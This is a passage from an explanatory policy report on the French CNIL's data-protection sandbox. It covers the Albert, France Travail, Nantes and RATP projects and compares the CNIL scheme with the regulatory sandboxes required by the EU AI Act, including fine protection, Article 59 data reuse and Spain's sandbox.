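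CNIL staff still listed DINUM among the sandbox participants on 8 February 2024, in slides for the conference where Péronne and Baron presented the Nantes project. But the April 2025 summary omits Albert, and the CNIL's annual report for 2025 mentions only three projects supported in 2024. This suggests that Albert left the programme early, though the CNIL may simply have counted the projects in the summary. Neither the CNIL nor DINUM appears to have explained the omission publicly.

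The gap matters because Albert was the most general of the four projects, and many public bodies could have used advice on an assistant that helps answer questions from the public. Two of the four applicants that received lighter help were also working on assistants, for the national public-service website and its equivalent in New Caledonia, but the summary does not cover them either.

DINUM has continued to work on AI assistants. *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026), a report by three government inspectorates, describes a trial of DINUM's "Assistant IA" with at most 10,000 testers. It is unknown whether Albert or the CNIL's advice influenced that tool.

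According to the CNIL's summary, the other three projects finished their support at different times, so the wait for publication varied:

| Project | Support in 2024 | Advice written | From end of support to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| France Travail | January to June | December 2024 | about 10 months |
| Nantes Métropole | January to July | March 2025 | about 9 months |
| RATP | January to April | January 2025 | about 12 months |

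The CNIL published the three texts together, so the France Travail advice came out four months after it was written. Publishing each text when it was ready would have helped other public bodies sooner. Many were working on AI at the time. Letier and colleagues reported that by April 2026, DINUM's incomplete list of AI products in central government had more than 140 entries. Those bodies had some guidance in the meantime, because the CNIL had published general recommendations on deploying generative AI before the end of 2024.

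## Can it serve as a model for the sandboxes the EU AI Act requires?

The CNIL sandbox is a good model for part of what the AI Act requires, mainly early advice from a regulator and published lessons. But a sandbox under the Act must also be open to a much wider range of applicants. It can include trials in real conditions, and it protects participants from some fines if they follow the authority's guidance. The CNIL has no experience of these features in its own programme.

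### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires every member state to have at least one national AI regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the deadline from 2 August 2026. A country can run its sandbox jointly with others, or join an existing one that gives it equivalent national coverage.

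The sandboxes the AI Act requires are for providers, meaning organisations that develop an AI system and release it under their own name. A provider develops, trains and tests its system under an authority's supervision for a limited time before release, following a plan the two have agreed.

The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the European Commission, to open an EU-level sandbox. With some exceptions, it would cover systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would therefore normally handle a chatbot that Mistral built on its own model, while the French authorities would handle France Travail's tool, which used Mistral's model but came from a different organisation.

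The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A sandbox that opened on the last permitted day would have only four months before the first of these duties applied. The authority may take three of those months to answer applicants, and the CNIL's support lasts six months. France would have to open its sandbox well before the deadline to help the first providers affected.

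The Commission released a draft of the detailed rules for AI Act sandboxes, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), in December 2025. It adopted the final version, Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026, according to *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. The final recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, call for uniform selection criteria, common templates and recognition of a sandbox's results across the EU. Some of the draft's details may have changed before adoption.

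### How the two schemes compare

| | CNIL sandbox | AI regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Three to five projects per edition, on a set theme | Any provider that meets the criteria, with priority for small firms |
| Plan | A roadmap of issues, agreed at the start | A sandbox plan with objectives, an end date and safeguards |
| Real-world testing | Not part of the support | Allowed, on terms agreed with the authority |
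| Power to suspend | Only the CNIL's ordinary enforcement powers | The authority can stop the tests or end participation if it cannot reduce serious risks |
| Final document | Written recommendations, with no attestation of compliance | An exit report and, on request, written proof of the activities completed |
| Publication | The CNIL publishes a summary | The exit report is public only if both sides agree |
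| Fines | No protection | Protection for participants who follow the plan and guidance in good faith |

The CNIL's biggest change would have to be in how it gives access to the sandbox. Article 58 of the EU AI Act requires AI sandboxes to offer "broad and equal access" and keep up with demand, whereas the CNIL's health edition had about 60 applicants for four places. The final recitals allow an authority to consider its capacity and to favour some sectors for a time. But they refer to several sectors at once, and the sandbox is still meant to serve the whole country. One call a year on a single theme would be hard to reconcile with this.

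Applicants would also have more rights. They could appeal against a refusal, and the authority would have to answer applications within three months. In the older-people edition, the CNIL announced its choices three and a half months after applications closed.

The selection criteria are more alike. The draft's list covered the applicant's regulatory difficulties, what others could learn, public interest, innovation, and the proposal's maturity and economic viability. The CNIL has used most of these in some form, and asks companies for a business plan. In March 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, doubted that authorities could judge economic viability. The final recitals mention only maturity. The draft's list did not include the CNIL's preference for applicants already committed to compliance, and an authority would have to justify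 adding it.

An exit report has more legal weight than the CNIL's recommendations. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, and notified bodies, which certify some high-risk systems, must take it "positively into account". This should speed up their checks "to a reasonable extent". But according to the final recitals, leaving the sandbox is not an approval and creates no presumption that the system complies. The CNIL's sandbox does not end with a certificate either.

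The CNIL would also have to write its conclusions faster. Under the draft, authorities had two months after a project ended to deliver the exit report. In the AI edition, the CNIL took about six to nine months after the end of support to write its advice.

The CNIL's publication practice is better for outsiders than the AI Act's rules, despite the delays. The Act lets a provider keep its exit report from the public. The draft allowed the authority to publish key findings that were not confidential, and the EDPS asked the Commission to clarify whether this applied only when the participant had refused to publish the full report. French companies and public bodies could lose useful information if the new sandbox replaced the CNIL's summaries with reports that participants could withhold. The Act still requires annual public reports on each sandbox, including incidents and lessons learned, though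 an authority can choose to publish only extracts.

Real-world testing could have answered some questions that the CNIL had to leave open. RATP, for instance, could have tried its sensors in one station while the CNIL checked how easily someone could match silhouettes to camera footage. The CNIL would have had to agree safeguards for passengers beforehand and stop the trial if it could not reduce a serious risk. RATP would still have had to comply with the GDPR. Because supervising a live trial is a different job from reviewing a design, the CNIL would need people who can do it.

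### Who is protected from fines?

Article 57(12) protects participants from fines under the AI Act if they keep to the sandbox plan and terms of participation and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws, such as the GDPR, if the authority responsible for that law was "actively involved" in supervising the system and gave guidance on complying with it.

If France Travail had developed its training adviser in an AI regulatory sandbox under the AI Act, with the CNIL helping to supervise it, and had followed the guidance, the CNIL could not have fined it for a breach of the GDPR that the guidance had failed to prevent. France Travail had no such protection in the CNIL's own sandbox.

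The protection has limits. Participants remain liable for damage their experiments cause to other people. Authorities keep their corrective powers, so the CNIL could still order a participant to change a system or stop using it. The article does not define "actively involved", so it is unclear whether a few meetings would be enough. It grants the protection to "prospective providers", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a company whose system is already on the market. The draft would have admitted such a company if it planned a substantial modification.

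This affects the adviser as well as the participant. If the CNIL gives poor advice in its own sandbox, it can still fine the organisation later, though that would be awkward. In an AI regulatory sandbox, it would have given up that option, so it might give more careful advice, or vaguer advice that commits it to less.

The CNIL fined France Travail in January 2026, reportedly because poor security had let attackers reach jobseekers' data in early 2024. The fine has no known link to the sandbox tool. The CNIL was advising France Travail on the tool around the time of the breach, but support for one project does not cover the rest of an organisation. Article 57(12) would probably not have helped either, because it protects work done under a sandbox plan, not an organisation's general security.

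### Would Article 59 have helped Nantes?

Article 59 allows participants to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose to develop, train and test certain AI systems in the public interest. The European Commission's *Recital 140* explains that this provides a legal basis under the GDPR, but that the GDPR's other duties still apply.

Ekonom'IA, the water-saving project in Nantes, is a useful test because it wanted to combine data from several public bodies. The European Commission's *Article 59*, a page on its AI Act help desk, sets out the conditions, and a project must meet all of them:

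| Condition | Would Ekonom'IA meet it? |
|---|---|
| The system serves a substantial public interest in a listed area | Probably: the list includes environmental protection and the quality of public services |
| The data are necessary to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymous or synthetic data would not work | Probably not |
| The provider monitors for high risks to people and can stop the processing | Yes, with preparation |
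| The data stay in a separate, protected environment with restricted access | Yes, with preparation |
| Nobody shares personal data created in the sandbox outside it | Yes, but the household comparisons could not leave the sandbox while they identified anyone |
| The processing leads to no measures or decisions affecting the people concerned, and leaves their data rights intact | Yes for training, but doubtful if Nantes printed advice on real bills |
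| The provider deletes the data at the end | Yes, but a live service would need data again |
| The provider keeps logs and full documentation, and the authority publishes a short summary | Yes |

The second condition is the main obstacle. High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and Article 59 covers only data needed to meet them. Ekonom'IA would not have controlled the water supply or decided who could receive a service, so it is unlikely to count as high-risk. The Omnibus makes this even less likely, because systems used only for purposes such as user assistance or service efficiency would not count as safety components under the Act unless a failure would endanger health or safety.

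Oddly, a city could use Article 59 more easily for a risky system than for a fairly harmless one. An authority might interpret the article more leniently if Nantes chose to meet the high-risk requirements voluntarily, but the text refers to data "necessary for complying" with them, which suggests an obligation.

If Ekonom'IA counted as high-risk, Nantes would still have to show that it needed real data. Its tests on fictitious household data could weaken its case, since that data kept the statistical properties the project expected. But the CNIL had told Nantes to check the results on real data, which is a good argument that the fictitious data was not enough.

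Tax secrecy would probably still block the Nantes project. Article 59(3) preserves national laws that restrict data to the purposes named in those laws. Article 59 also permits a participant to reuse data, but does not oblige another public body to share them. The CNIL had largely settled the question of legal basis, and Nantes already had a likely one under the GDPR, so Article 59 would only have added a second. Nantes still needed a French law that allowed the exchange.

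Many other projects will also fall outside Article 59. The EDPS asked the Commission to state in a recital that these projects still need a valid legal basis under data protection law. The final recitals contain no such statement, but the requirement still applies. Some companies may wrongly assume that a place in the sandbox makes their use of data lawful, so participants will still need advice on legal bases, which the CNIL gave in every published edition.

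### Who will run the French sandbox?

In September 2025, the French government proposed dividing supervision of the AI Act among existing regulators. The DGCCRF, the directorate for consumer protection and competition, would coordinate them. In its annual report for 2025, the CNIL said it expected to oversee most high-risk systems. It is unclear whether French law had confirmed these roles by December 2026, or which authority will run the national AI sandbox.

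The CNIL will be involved either way, because Article 57(10) requires data protection authorities to take part in the sandbox whenever a system processes personal data. The same rule covers authorities that provide or support access to data. In a case like Ekonom'IA, this could bring the bodies that hold the data into the project from the start, though it would not change what they may legally share.

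The CNIL's capacity is a concern because its AI department is small and many AI projects use personal data. The AI Act requires member states to give sufficient resources to the authorities that run the sandboxes, but does not set a number of staff.

France could keep the CNIL sandbox alongside the one the AI Act requires, since the Act leaves other sandboxes in place. The CNIL sandbox would suit projects that raise difficult GDPR questions but do not need a trial, and projects that do not use AI. But a company that could choose between the two might prefer the AI Act sandbox because it offers protection from fines.

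### Spain's sandbox and the debate over design

Spain's sandbox offers the clearest contrast with the CNIL's. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that it opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems. The CNIL has selected 16 projects, some of them not involving AI, in four editions. In December 2025 the Spanish AI agency, AESIA, published guidelines on complying with the AI Act, based on its early experience. That was within about a year of the sandbox's opening, sooner than the CNIL published anything from its AI edition.

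Spain's experience is also more relevant to the new sandboxes because participants there worked on the high-risk requirements. The CNIL advised its projects on the GDPR, and its comments on the AI Act were secondary. However, twelve participants and a set of guidelines are not evidence that the Spanish systems became safer or reached the market sooner.

Few other countries could serve as a model. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, in which Spain had the only working AI sandbox in the EU. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced their plans.

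The argument for the French model is strongest on advice. A 2020 OECD report found that sandboxes may help authorities talk to newcomers to a market. The CNIL has done this since 2021, and De Gasperis praised the cooperation in the sandbox's health edition. CNIL staff have practice in selecting projects, agreeing on a list of questions and turning the answers into public advice, skills that a new authority would need time to learn.

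The main argument against using the CNIL sandbox as a model is that it covers too little of the process. Claudio Novelli and colleagues, whose work Marcelin summarises, divide a sandbox into the stages before, during and after testing. The CNIL has a developed procedure for choosing projects and a way of publishing results, but no testing stage. Novelli and colleagues also want different tracks for systems at different stages of development, because an early design and a nearly finished product need different help. The CNIL accepts only projects that can still change their main choices. A sandbox that copied this rule would exclude companies with a finished prototype, which may be most in need of testing before certification.

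To deal with this, France could use the CNIL's method as the early track and add a second track for testing. The larger difficulty is scale. Marcelin reports a World Bank warning, based on financial technology, that extra paperwork and a lack of resources can outweigh a sandbox's benefits. The CNIL can give each project close attention because it accepts very few. If it had to take 30 projects with the same staff, each might get little more than the single meeting it offered some unsuccessful applicants in the health edition.

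Differences between countries could also cause problems. Marcelin warns that some authorities may have more resources than others, and that companies may choose the least strict sandbox. Because results must be recognised across the EU, a lenient authority could affect people in other countries. The common criteria and templates in the new regulation should help, but they cannot ensure that authorities examine systems equally closely. Differences would be easier to notice if authorities published detailed reasoning, as the CNIL does.

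The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) describes whether sandboxes can deliver both innovation and safety as an open and contested question. The final recitals provide for evaluations of the AI sandboxes, possibly by an independent body. Authorities could help by collecting information on participants and rejected applicants, starting with the first group.

EU policy on sandboxes in general is moving towards more flexibility. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a recommendation on common principles for sandboxes in all fields. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on the principles in December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles allow temporary exemptions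 from specific legal requirements within a sandbox, but the recommendation is not binding and cannot override the GDPR.
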